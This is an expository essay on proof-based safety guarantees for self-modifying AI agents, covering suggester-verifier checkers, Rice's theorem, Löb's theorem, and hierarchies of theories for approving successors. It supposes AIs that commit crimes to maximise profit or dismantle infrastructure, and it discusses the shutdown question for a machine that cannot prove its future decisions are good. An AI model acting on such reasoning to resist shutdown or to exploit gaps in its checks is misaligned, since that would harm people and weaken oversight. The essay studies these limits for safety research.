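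Refusing an action is safe only if the default is safe. A drifting probe can wait, but an aircraft about to land can't stop in mid-air. Its default might be to climb and circle, so a checker would have to keep fuel in reserve for this, just as it kept a reserve for the probe's heating. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as a fallback that is "at least unlikely to destroy the world". They relate their design to AI researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of building a system that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. The fallback and the verifier serve to avoid destruction, while the suggester searches for beneficial actions.

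### Approving a successor that will make its own choices

In this model, self-modification is an action like any other. The agent takes an action *a* that leaves it with a new policy, π′, and this policy will choose its next action. Before the agent does so, the suggester has to prove that the change is at least as good as the old default. Fallenstein and Soares derive this from three premises:

- The value of the change is the average of what π′ achieves after each observation it might receive, weighted by their probabilities. The average includes a term for cases where outside interference prevents the agent from observing and acting in the normal way.
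- This average would be at least as high as the value of the old default even if the successor always took its own default action.
- After every observation, the successor does at least as well as its own default.

Suppose the old default is worth 0.40. If the agent installs π′, there is a 70 percent chance that it will next observe *x*, a 20 percent chance that it will observe *y*, and a 10 percent chance of interference, which has a value of 0.3. The successor's default action is worth 0.5 after *x* and 0.4 after *y*. If the successor took only default actions, the change would be worth

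0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.46.

If the successor always does at least as well as its own default, the change is worth at least 0.46 whatever the successor chooses. This is more than 0.40, so the agent can approve the change without knowing what the successor will do after *x* or after *y*.

The premise that the successor never does worse than its default is a criterion guarantee, and the agent has to prove it from the successor's code. If the successor also has a suggester and a verifier, the agent can show that the successor will take either its default action or an action with a valid proof. To conclude that an action with a proof is good, the agent must also trust the successor's proofs. Löb's theorem makes that trust difficult to justify when both use the same proof system.

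### The objection from Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 about properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. This may seem to make it impossible to guarantee a criterion without knowing the action.

The fuel criterion illustrates the proof. Suppose an algorithm could decide, for every control program, whether it would ever leave the probe with less than 20 units on an unlimited flight. For any program M, we can write a control program that makes the probe wait while M runs and then burns all the fuel if M finishes. This control program breaks the criterion if M finishes and meets it if M runs forever. The algorithm could therefore decide whether any program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no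 algorithm can do this.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites Rice's theorem among several results related to the unpredictability of intelligent systems. It also quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who write that Turing and Alonzo Church showed it is impossible to ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. If this means every individual algorithm, the proof about insertion sort is a counterexample. Turing and Church ruled out a general method that works for all programs, but people can still prove such properties of some programs.

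An agent choosing a successor can accept only programs that come with a proof of safety and reject all others. Checking a proof always finishes because the proof has a finite number of lines. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the agent only has to decide whether the given proof is valid, not whether an arbitrary program is safe.

However, the agent will reject some safe programs. Some may have a proof that nobody has found. Others have no proof in the agent's proof system, if that system proves only true statements. If every safe control program had a proof, someone could find out whether M finishes by running M while searching for a proof that the corresponding control program is safe. If M finishes, running it will reveal this, and if M doesn't finish, the search will eventually find the proof. This would be a general method for deciding whether programs finish, which Turing showed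 can't exist.

Whether this loss matters depends on how useful the rejected programs are. A designer can often build a successor in a way that makes its safety easy to prove. The probe's checker is an extreme example. It guarantees the fuel level with any planner, so nobody has to find out whether the planner would waste fuel if left alone. The planner might run forever without proposing anything, but the designer can set a deadline after which the probe waits.

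A more practical worry is that proofs can be hard to find. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that logical certainty brings "a degree of inefficiency that prevents intelligent behavior". He points out that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. This is a serious objection to an agent that does all its thinking by proof, but a weaker one to the suggester-verifier architecture, where the suggester can get its ideas in any way, including by statistical learning. The suggester still has to prove that each idea is acceptable, which is easy when the check only requires subtracting one fuel figure from another, but may be very hard when it must cover everything a complicated plan will do.

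Fallenstein and Soares consider formal logic a natural tool for reasoning about source code, though they acknowledge it is a poor one for reasoning about the physical environment. They expect self-improving systems to use some form of it when those systems need very high confidence that a future version's code has a certain property.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A criterion guarantee doesn't determine which permitted action the successor will take, so it assures only the value of the worst one. If *P* is the set of permitted actions and U(*a*) is the value of an action, the assured value is the minimum of U(*a*) over *P*. Suppose the probe can photograph a moon, wait, or throw away its camera, and its designers value these actions at 40, 0, and −50, respectively. All three leave more than 20 units of fuel, so the checker passes all of them. From the guarantee alone, the designers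 know only that the result will be no worse than −50.

The designers may expect much more than this because they know that the planner favors taking photographs. They could no longer rely on this if someone installed a different planner, but the fuel guarantee would still hold because it doesn't depend on the planner's preferences.

They could also choose a stricter criterion. If the probe had to prove that each action was at least as good as waiting, it could no longer throw away the camera, and the assured value would rise to 0. Demanding a value of at least 30 would raise it further, but then the probe couldn't wait, so it would have no permitted action when no moon was within range. Stricter criteria may also exclude good actions that the proposer can't prove are good.

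The guarantee also doesn't cover side effects that the criterion leaves out. The fuel checker would approve a plan in which the probe hits another spacecraft, as long as 20 units of fuel remained. *Look Before You Leap* argues that whether a check can catch a mistake in advance depends on how the check represents the action, not on the model that proposed it. A checker that receives only fuel figures can't detect a collision, however intelligent the planner is.

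Hibbard gives more drastic examples. A machine whose goal is to play chess as well as possible might dismantle human infrastructure, and even human bodies, to make more circuits for itself. If it faced a stronger chess machine, it might smash its opponent. He also imagines the head of a large corporation telling an AI to "maximize profits". Most people would balance this instruction against norms such as not killing or stealing. The AI would consider the legal consequences of a crime, but would commit the crime if it found a way to avoid them. Hibbard concludes that an AI will respect social norms only if its explicit instructions include them. A proof that the machine will play strong chess, or that the AI will increase profits, would not rule out any of these actions.

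Errors in the agent's model of the world can also undermine a guarantee about outcomes. Suppose the probe's engine uses 10 percent more fuel than the checker assumes. An action that should use 80 of its 100 units will use 88, leaving 12 instead of 20. The checker's arithmetic is correct, but its premise about fuel use is false. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the function EU contains essentially everything the agent believes about its environment. If EU is wrong, the suggester may produce a valid proof that a harmful action is better than the default.

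Hibbard gives three reasons why any agent's model of its environment will be an approximation. The agent has limited observations, limited computing power for drawing conclusions from them, and must rely on somewhat arbitrary assumptions about the initial probabilities of different environments. He infers that an agent can at best establish a probability that its statements about the world are true. He extends this to statements about the agent's own internal states, because these exist in physical hardware and nobody can be absolutely certain about physical events.

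A safety margin can help with errors of limited size. If the probe uses at most 10 percent more fuel than predicted, and its tank holds no more than 100 units, the designers can set the checker's threshold at 28 units instead of 20. The largest action the checker will then pass from a full tank is predicted to use 72 units and could actually use up to 79.2, which leaves at least 20.8. Smaller actions, or actions from a less full tank, leave at least as much, and waiting remains available as the default even when the tank holds less than 28. But the designers still have to measure engines to get evidence that the error never exceeds 10 percent.

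Finally, the criterion itself may be wrong. The designers may have required 20 units because the original flight home took that much, but the probe now has a more distant destination. It can meet the criterion at every step and still be unable to return. A criterion may also be too strict. Hibbard considers the rule "Do not kill any humans or allow them to be killed", which may be impossible to obey when a hitman is about to shoot someone. A checker that enforced it would then reject every option, including doing nothing. Hibbard notes that telling the agent to minimise the number of deaths would avoid the impossibility, but would turn the rule into an optimisation problem that an agent with limited resources can solve only approximately.

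### Does unpredictability make an agent unsafe?

Yampolskiy argues that unpredictable actions are a problem for safety even when people know a system's goals. He calls a system unpredictable if people can't "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions it will take to achieve those goals. His proof applies the argument for Vinge's principle to superintelligence (a system smarter than any person), so the proof has the same exceptions.

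Yampolskiy says that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are undesirable and unsafe. Someone who can predict the overall outcome but not the steps can't tell which path the system will take. He concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible, but that people can still make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

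The point about paths is a good objection to a criterion that covers only the final outcome. Yudkowsky's airport passenger may be confident that he will reach the airport, but his friend could still drive along the pavement to get there. The passenger can rule this out without predicting the route if he knows that his friend will stay on the road, which is a criterion for every action along the way. Similarly, most of the probe's 10³⁰ sequences might use too much fuel, and the agent can't predict which sequence the successor will choose, but it knows that the successor won't choose a wasteful one.

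Yampolskiy's own survey of the subject includes cases where people can predict something general about a process they can't follow in detail. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics exclude some futures even in a world dominated by AI. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these systems, nobody can predict every cell without running every step. They found that they could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of those systems while ignoring the small-scale details.

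Unpredictability does not seem to be the main obstacle to complete safety either. If Hibbard is right about models, nobody can be certain how even a perfectly predictable action will affect the physical world. A doctor may know exactly which drug a machine will give a patient without knowing that the patient is allergic to it.

Unpredictability still makes the choice of criterion more important. Someone who knows an action in advance can notice a danger that nobody had thought to write down. If she knows only that the action will meet a criterion, the criterion must already cover everything that matters. Even exact prediction helps only if she can recognise the danger. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's account of "strong cognitive uncontainability", in which an agent uses facts people don't know to devise strategies they wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. A person might correctly predict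 every chemical such an agent will mix without realising that the product is poisonous.

It is hard to write a criterion that covers everything that matters and that an agent can check. "No person comes to harm" covers dangers nobody has thought of, but checking it requires a model of everything that can harm people. A list of actions that people already understand is much easier to check. However, it would exclude most of the new strategies that make a more capable successor worth having. The agent can ask the proposer to prove that a new strategy is harmless, but the proof will be only as good as its definition of harm and its model of the world.

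## Why a proof-based agent cannot simply trust its own future proofs

A verifier can ensure that a successor never acts without a valid proof. To approve that successor, the present agent must also conclude that the actions will be good because they have proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* that an agent reasoning in the most direct way can't reach this conclusion. They were looking for agents that tile, meaning agents that approve successors like themselves. The direct approach fails even when the successor has the same goal and the same standards of proof, which should make it the easiest to approve. They called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

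### Theories, proofs and soundness

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms and rules for deriving sentences from them. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for reasoning by induction. A proof in a theory T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. T proves a sentence *p* if some proof in T ends with *p*.

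This definition doesn't mention truth. If someone adds "0 = 1" to the axioms, the theory will have valid proofs of false sentences. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false sentences.

In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, which lets a theory of arithmetic prove things about its own proofs. Let T be such a theory, and let □*p* stand for "T proves *p*". T is sound when □*p* → *p* holds for every sentence *p*, meaning that everything T proves is true (Weaver 2013, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*). When T proves □*p*, it proves that a proof of *p* exists, which is not the same as proving *p*.

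### The approval that fails

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal G and takes an action *b* only if T proves "*b* leads to G". Suppose the agent controls a space probe and its goal is to bring the probe home. Its options include firing the engine briefly, dumping all the fuel, and building a successor to take over the controls. Building the successor is an action like any other, so T must first prove that doing so leads to G.

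The successor has the same goal, uses the same theory and follows the same rule. The agent can read its code and see that the engine responds only to valid proofs. As before, D(*b*) means that the successor does *b*, and the criterion C(*b*) is now "*b* leads to G". From the code, the agent can prove:

> ∀*b* (D(*b*) → □C(*b*)): whatever the successor does, T proves that it leads to G.

To approve the successor, it needs a criterion guarantee:

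> ∀*b* (D(*b*) → C(*b*)): whatever the successor does leads to G.

The two sentences differ only by a □. To get from one to the other, the agent needs what we can call the reliability premise:

> ∀*b* (□C(*b*) → C(*b*)): whatever T proves to lead to G does lead to G.

This premise is that T is sound for sentences about which actions lead to G. The agent acts only on what T proves, so T itself has to prove the premise.

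The agent also has to know that the successor will do something, because a successor that never acts meets the criterion without bringing the probe home. Weaver notes that this may be easy to show if there is a slow but certain way to reach G and the successor's job is to look for a faster one.

LaVictoire (2015), in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, tells the same story about an AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which wants to build Deep Thought 2.0. It seems that Deep Thought 1.0 can trust its successor if it knows that the successor has the same goals, acts only on what it deduces to be good, and makes reliable deductions. The model fails at the last condition, which LaVictoire calls an "innocent-sounding step".

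The agent can act on a proof it already has without proving anything about the other proofs T might contain. Once it has proved that a short burn leads to G, for example, it fires the engine without first proving that T is sound. Because the agent relies on T like this all the time, trusting its future proofs sounds innocent too. But to justify that trust, it would have to prove something about proofs it doesn't have yet.

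### Löb's theorem

Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to "T does not prove this sentence". Leon Henkin later asked about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to "T proves this sentence". According to Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, this was the question that led Löb to his theorem, published in 1955:

> If T proves □*p* → *p*, then T proves *p*.

The theorem holds for Peano arithmetic and for stronger theories of the usual kind. T can prove "if T proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it can prove 2 + 2 = 4 anyway. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". The theorem also settles Henkin's question. His sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so T proves □*p* → *p* for it and therefore proves the sentence.

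The proof resembles Curry's paradox. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese". Suppose it is true. Then its condition is met, so the moon is made of cheese. This shows that if the sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese, which is exactly what the sentence states. The sentence is therefore true, and the moon is made of cheese. Löb's argument replaces "true" with "provable in T", which turns the paradox into a theorem. A review essay in *Inference* (2021) discusses how logicians use self-reference both to prove deep theorems and to derive contradictions.

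Let *p* be any sentence for which T proves □*p* → *p*. Gödel's coding makes it possible to write a sentence ψ that T proves to be equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then *p*", or □ψ → *p*. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T also proves the equivalent sentence □ψ → *p*.
2. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can carry out. So if T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ.
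3. From □ψ → *p* and □ψ, T proves *p*. This shows that if T proves ψ, it proves *p*. T can follow this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □*p*.
4. T also proves □*p* → *p*, by assumption. Putting the two together, T proves □ψ → *p*.
5. But □ψ → *p* is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. By the same mechanical check as before, T proves □ψ. Together with □ψ → *p*, this gives *p*.

The assumption that T trusts its proofs of *p* is used only at step 4. The earlier steps hold for any *p*, even if *p* is false.

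Weaver gives an intuitive reason for the result. A general statement that provable sentences are true covers every proof, including proofs that use the statement itself, so relying on it may be circular. The sentence ψ in Löb's proof makes this circularity explicit.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let *p* be "0 = 1". Since "0 = 1" is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. So if T proves that it is consistent, it also proves 0 = 1.

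### Why the probe's agent cannot approve its successor

Suppose T proved the reliability premise. The premise covers every action, so T would prove "if T proves that dumping the fuel leads to G, then dumping the fuel leads to G". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that dumping the fuel leads to G. The same argument works for any other action, such as switching off the radio or flying into the sun. T would prove that every action leads to G, so the agent's rule would allow it to take any of them without building a successor.

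A sound theory can prove the premise only if every action leads to G, in which case the agent hardly needs to vet anything. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines the Löbian obstacle as the inability to trust later agents' conclusions in this way.

The agent needs the premise only for actions that the successor might take, but it can't exclude a bad action, such as dumping the fuel, by proving that T has no proof that the action leads to G. Such a proof would be enough, because the successor will dump the fuel only if T proves that this leads to G. But an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so showing that T fails to prove even one would show that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

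None of this makes the successor dangerous. If T is sound, every action the successor takes will lead to G. The probe's designers may well believe that T is sound and be willing to launch the successor. The agent has the same evidence about the code, but its rule doesn't let it act on a belief that T can't prove.

The obstacle also doesn't affect every criterion guarantee. If a checker passes an action only when 20 units of fuel will remain, it just does a subtraction. The agent can prove facts about subtraction directly, without inferring that something is true because T proves it. The agent needs the reliability premise when its successor may take any action that has a proof, including actions and arguments nobody has thought of yet. A more capable successor would also be most useful in this case.

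The same problem arises when the agent maximizes utility instead of pursuing a goal G that it either reaches or misses. A Gödel machine, a design from Jürgen Schmidhuber's research group, rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. A MIRI paper, quoted in a reply under LaVictoire's notes, describes a Gödel machine that is due to turn into a second one but considers an alternative with a slightly different proof searcher. The machine has to show that the alternative will achieve at least as much utility as the planned successor. The natural argument is that the alternative will also make only rewrites it has proved useful, but this again requires the machine to assume that what its successor proves is true.

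### Endorsing one judgement and endorsing all of them

Now suppose the agent knows that the successor will choose the short burn, and also has the successor's proof that the short burn leads to G. If the agent checks every line of the proof and finds it correct, it has itself proved in T that the short burn leads to G, and it doesn't need the reliability premise. Exact prediction therefore avoids the obstacle, provided that the agent also has the proof. But the agent would have to check such a proof for everything the successor will ever do, which is the work it was trying to avoid.

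A proof-based agent needs to know the proof behind an action as well as the action itself. Weaver imagines a machine M that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same theory. The assistant reports that it has proved A, a sentence that would entitle M to act. M learns from the report only that A is provable (□A), and it can't infer A from that. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though, in Weaver's words, it "knows perfectly well" how the check will turn out. The same problem can arise when M works alone. It might find a short proof that A is provable, while the proof of A itself is too long for any machine to write out.

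The obstacle also comes up for a single known sentence, but this doesn't show that it has nothing to do with unknown actions. Weaver points out that the single case has an easy remedy. The designers can change M's rule so that a proof of □A entitles it to act whenever a proof of A would. M can then act on the assistant's report.

Handing over control is harder, because the first agent has to "globally affirm the correctness", as Weaver puts it, of any judgement the second might make. The changed rule doesn't help the probe's agent, because the agent has no particular sentence to apply it to. It can't apply the rule to "T proves that the short burn leads to G", since it doesn't know that the successor will choose the short burn. It knows only that whichever action the successor chooses will have a proof.

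Weaver gives an example in which T proves that every case has a proof but can't prove the general statement. Let A(*n*) be the sentence "the number *n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that each of these sentences is provable, or ∀*n* □A(*n*), by considering two cases. Either *n* does not code such a proof, and a finite calculation confirms this, or it does, and T is inconsistent and proves everything. But ∀*n* A(*n*) states that T is consistent, which T can't prove if it is consistent. Likewise, in the probe's case, the agent can't conclude that the successor's actions will all lead to G just from knowing that each will have a proof.

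One of Weaver's suggestions is to let the second agent think but not act. It would send its theorems to the first agent, which would take all the actions. The first agent would then only have to decide whether to trust one judgement at a time. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. This suits a theorem-proving assistant, but it doesn't help when the second agent has to replace the first or work out of its reach.

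### Assuming that one's own reasoning is reliable

A reader of LaVictoire's notes suggested that the agent aim for something weaker, namely "if my decisions are reliable, so are my successor's". This is easy to prove when both use T, and the reader asked whether it was enough for all practical purposes.

Whether an agent can trust its own future proofs depends on how it uses the condition "if my formal system is consistent". According to one reply, the agent would be working in a system that takes its own consistency as an axiom. Such a system can prove its consistency in one line, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that.

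Another reader defended the proposal as a change to the rule for acting, not to the theory. The agent would do *b* whenever T proves "if T is reliable, then *b* leads to G". This avoids the contradiction, but it amounts to acting on proofs in a stronger theory, T⁺, which is T plus the axiom that T is reliable. A successor with the same rule would also act on proofs in T⁺. To approve it, the agent would have to prove in T⁺ that T⁺ is reliable, and Löb's theorem applies to T⁺ just as it does to T. The agent could approve a successor that used only T, but then each generation would have a weaker theory than the one before.

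### Agents that do not rely on perfect proof

Several readers of LaVictoire's notes objected to the whole model. One said that nothing in AI or cognitive science suggests that agents work by deduction. Another said that people escape the problem because they sometimes accept new axioms and don't run on formal systems.

Hibbard argues that any model of the environment rests on arbitrary assumptions, so proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. If he is right, insisting on proof benefits an agent less than it seems to, and the agent has less reason to accept a rule that prevents it from approving a good successor.

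In his notes, LaVictoire explains that researchers study formal systems because it is easier to prove theorems about them, and hope the results will still hold under more realistic conditions. In one respect they do. A version of Löb's theorem holds for proof searches of limited length, so an agent doesn't avoid the obstacle merely because it has too little time to find every proof.

Ahrenbach argues that the problem extends to knowledge and belief. In the standard logic of knowledge, it is an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows this axiom. Replacing "T proves" with "the agent knows" in Löb's argument then shows that the agent knows every sentence. The standard logic of belief has a similar problem, because it has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this axiom, so by Löb's argument it believes a contradiction.

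These results require an agent that can form sentences such as "if I know this sentence, then *p*". Ahrenbach says that any human-like reasoner can do this, and that logicians already use self-reference to define common knowledge, where everybody knows something and everybody knows that this is so. The comparison isn't convincing, because common knowledge involves a milder kind of self-reference than Löb's proof needs, and logicians have added it to these systems without producing a contradiction.

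The argument also assumes that the agent knows every theorem of the logic, and that whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. People meet neither condition. Someone can believe that their beliefs are mostly true without believing everything, perhaps because they never complete the reasoning in Löb's proof, or because "mostly" doesn't let them draw a firm conclusion about any one belief.

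Löb's theorem doesn't show that every agent will be stuck, and people trust their own later judgement without using formal proof. But that doesn't explain what justifies their trust, or how to build an agent with the same ability. Using probability is one way to avoid the reliability premise, though the agent then needs some reason to think that its successor's estimates will be good. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that estimates quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. This reasoner would trust itself if, on learning that there was an argument for a quantity being large, it raised its estimate before seeing the argument. The paper leaves open whether such a rule would work, because nobody yet understands the reasoner well enough to tell.

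### Keeping the same code

An agent might also avoid the obstacle by never modifying itself. It can keep running its present code without proving anything if its designers exempt that choice from the rule that every action needs a proof. The designers can reasonably make this exemption if they themselves believe that T is sound.

The exemption can also cover some changes. Suppose the agent sorts lists by insertion sort and wants to switch to a faster method. It can prove that the two methods return the same output for every list just by comparing the two programs. If the new code will make the same decisions as the old, only sooner, the agent doesn't need to prove that those decisions are good. But the exemption doesn't cover a successor that searches for proofs in a new way, since it may find different proofs and take different actions. Deep Thought 2.0 wouldn't qualify, because it is built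 to deduce things its predecessor can't.

Even an agent that never changes its code has to make decisions whose results depend on what it does later. Suppose the probe can stop at a moon to collect more fuel. The fuel will help it get home only if the agent later burns it sensibly. To prove that the stop leads to G, the agent could plan every burn now, if it knows enough about the conditions it will meet. Otherwise, it has to prove that whatever it decides to do with the fuel will lead to G, so it needs the reliability premise again, with its own future self as the successor.

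The reader who proposed assuming one's own reliability noticed that the question comes up even for a machine that can't modify itself, if it considers why it shouldn't destroy itself. Whether it should depends on what it would achieve by continuing to run. If the machine can't prove that its later decisions would be good, it can't prove that it would lose anything by accepting a small reward for switching itself off.

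## Logical repairs, and a guarantee that never gets the job done

Löb's theorem blocks approval when an agent and its successor use the same theory, so the simplest repair is to give the successor a weaker one. Let T₀ be a standard theory such as ZFC set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom "if T₀ proves *p*, then *p*" for every sentence *p*. Let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. Each theory above T₀ then proves the reliability premise for the theory one level down, but not for itself.

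### Levels that run out

Suppose the space probe's agent uses T₅. It can approve a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ proves that if T₄ proves an action leads to the goal G, the action does lead to G. This covers everything the successor might do, including building a third agent, because the successor needs a proof in T₄ before it takes any action. The T₄ agent can approve a T₃ agent in the same way, and so on. After five handovers the agent uses T₀, and it can't approve any successor by this argument.

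Fallenstein and Soares describe the same countdown from T₇ and find it unsatisfactory. In their model, an agent that keeps its code is also choosing a successor. Even if designers started with a million levels, an agent that had to justify relying on its next decision once a second would use them up in less than 12 days.

Each handover also reduces mathematical strength. T₅ proves that T₄ is consistent, which T₄ can't prove about itself. The successor may be faster and more inventive than its maker, but it has fewer axioms to work with.

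### Making the level a variable

Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included in their 2013 paper, lets every generation use the same theory. The name comes from programming, where it refers to code that works unchanged on many types of data. A simple version adds to arithmetic a symbol κ, which stands for some unspecified whole number, along with axioms of this form:

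> If κ is greater than 0 and this theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

Suppose the agent must show that the probe's tank will hold at least 20 units for the next κ steps. Its successor will take over after one step, and will act only on a proof of the same claim, counted from the handover. By the axiom, the tank is safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. The agent checks the step before the handover directly, so the tank is safe for all κ steps. If κ is 0, there are no steps to check. The successor can approve the next agent in the same way.

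The axioms are consistent. When κ is 0, they hold trivially, so every theorem is true for that value. This makes the axioms true when κ is 1, so every theorem is true then too, and so on for every whole number. Anyone who follows this argument can conclude that the tank is safe forever.

The agent can't draw that conclusion itself. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because that would let it prove its own theory consistent. The method also requires the criterion to be trivial when κ is 0. "The probe gets home within κ steps" is false for κ = 0 unless the probe is already home, so the agent couldn't use that criterion to approve a handover.

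### An endless sequence of sound theories

Another approach is to number the theories upwards without end, so that each asserts the soundness of the next. The most direct definition makes each theory Peano arithmetic plus "whatever the next theory proves is true". Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, writes up a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence fits such a definition, even though it looks circular because each theory is defined by the next and there is no last theory to start from.

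Unfortunately, every theory in that sequence is inconsistent. This follows from a theorem that *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits to Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay. If a program can list a sequence of consistent theories that extend Peano arithmetic, then Peano arithmetic can't prove the general statement that each theory proves the next one consistent. The direct definition makes that statement easy to prove.

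A sequence can avoid this if arithmetic can verify each link separately but not all of them at once. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, achieves this with an odd-looking axiom:

> Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus "if the number *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

Assume that ZFC is consistent. For any particular *n*, arithmetic can prove by direct computation that *n* doesn't code a proof of a contradiction from ZFC, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. To prove that no *n* codes such a proof, arithmetic would have to prove that ZFC is consistent, which it can't do.

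Fallenstein shows that the theories are consistent as follows:

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let *n* be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ then has a false condition and adds nothing to arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ amounts to arithmetic plus "arithmetic is consistent", and each earlier theory adds one more statement of this kind. ZFC can prove all of them consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent".
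2. Now suppose T₀ is inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction in T₀, and step 1 would then let it prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would have to be inconsistent.
3. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ could prove that, but T₀ also proves the opposite. T₁ is therefore consistent, and the same argument covers T₂ and all the rest.

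The added axioms are therefore true, and the theories are sound.

An agent using Tₙ can prove only that its successor's theory is consistent, but for some criteria this is enough. One is "the tank never holds less than 20 units", provided that a finite calculation can determine the fuel level at any given step. If this claim were false, it would fail at some particular step, and the successor's theory could prove that by calculation, so the theory would be inconsistent if it also proved the claim. The agent knows that the theory is consistent, so if the theory proves the claim, the claim is true. Fallenstein's own example is the goal "do not destroy the world".

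Successive theories still get weaker, but none is weaker than Peano arithmetic. Fallenstein also shows that, from some point on, they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

This argument doesn't work for "the probe gets home at some time", because no single step could refute that claim. Łełyk and Walsh describe which sequences of this kind are possible. A theory is 1-consistent if it never falsely proves that some number has a property that a calculation can check. Programs can list infinite sequences of 1-consistent theories that each prove the next one 1-consistent. They can't do this for 2-consistency, which covers more complicated claims. For sequences that no program can list, what is possible depends partly on how each theory refers to the next.

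Some older sequences do give each theory full trust in the next, but their theories are unsound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories are consistent but prove false sentences. Łełyk and Walsh present a similar sequence by the logician Albert Visser, whose theories are consistent but not 1-consistent. Such a theory might prove that the probe will get home some day when it never will.

### Assertibility

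Weaver replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, whether or not this is a proof in some fixed theory. Weaver's axioms include "capture", which states that if *p*, then *p* is assertible. They omit the reverse, "release", which states that if *p* is assertible, then *p*, and which would be circular in the same way as a general trust in proofs.

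The difference matters for the sentence L, "L is not assertible". If L holds, capture makes L assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. With release, anyone could then infer that L isn't assertible, which is L, and the system would be inconsistent. Without release, the argument stops before the contradiction. For sentences about assertibility, Weaver also drops the law that either *p* or not-*p* holds, because that law would make a contradiction assertible.

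The resulting system proves that everything it proves is assertible. To make use of this, the designers let an agent act on "A is assertible" whenever it could act on A. Suppose the agent has proved "either A is true or A is provable", but doesn't know which. If A is true, capture makes it assertible, and if A is provable, it is also assertible. The agent may therefore act, even though ordinary logic wouldn't let it conclude A.

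Weaver's agents approve successors by nesting claims of assertibility. For example, "It is assertible that G is assertible" has two layers. The original agent may act if it proves that the action leads to G under κ₁ layers, and its successor needs κ₂ = κ₁ − 1 layers. Whenever the successor acts, it has proved that its action leads to G under κ₂ layers. What is provable is assertible, so the original agent can add one layer, which gives the κ₁ layers it needs. The successor can approve a third agent with κ₃ = κ₂ − 1 layers in the same way, and so on.

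κ₁ can't be an ordinary whole number, because no such number can go down by one forever. Weaver suggests thinking of it as "some unspecified very large number" and admits that the system is nonstandard. The agent also no longer proves that it will reach G. It proves only that G is assertible many times over, and without release it can't remove those layers of assertibility. Weaver proves that if the starting theory is sound, the basic system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, under any finite number of layers. He assumes, but doesn't prove, that this also holds for the system with the κ's.

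### Agents inside their environment

So far, the agent has only had to trust its successor's theory. In the suggester-verifier model of Fallenstein and Soares, it must also prove two things about its environment: that its action will leave the new policy in charge, apart from a known chance of interference, and that the successor's default policy is worth at least as much as its own. The agent still needs the reliability premise for the successor's theory, so Fallenstein and Soares bring in the countdown from T₇.

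The default has to be something the agent can evaluate. A Gödel machine's default is to keep running as a Gödel machine. If its theory were inconsistent, its future self could find a proof for any action, and might happen to choose the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing to run as it is.

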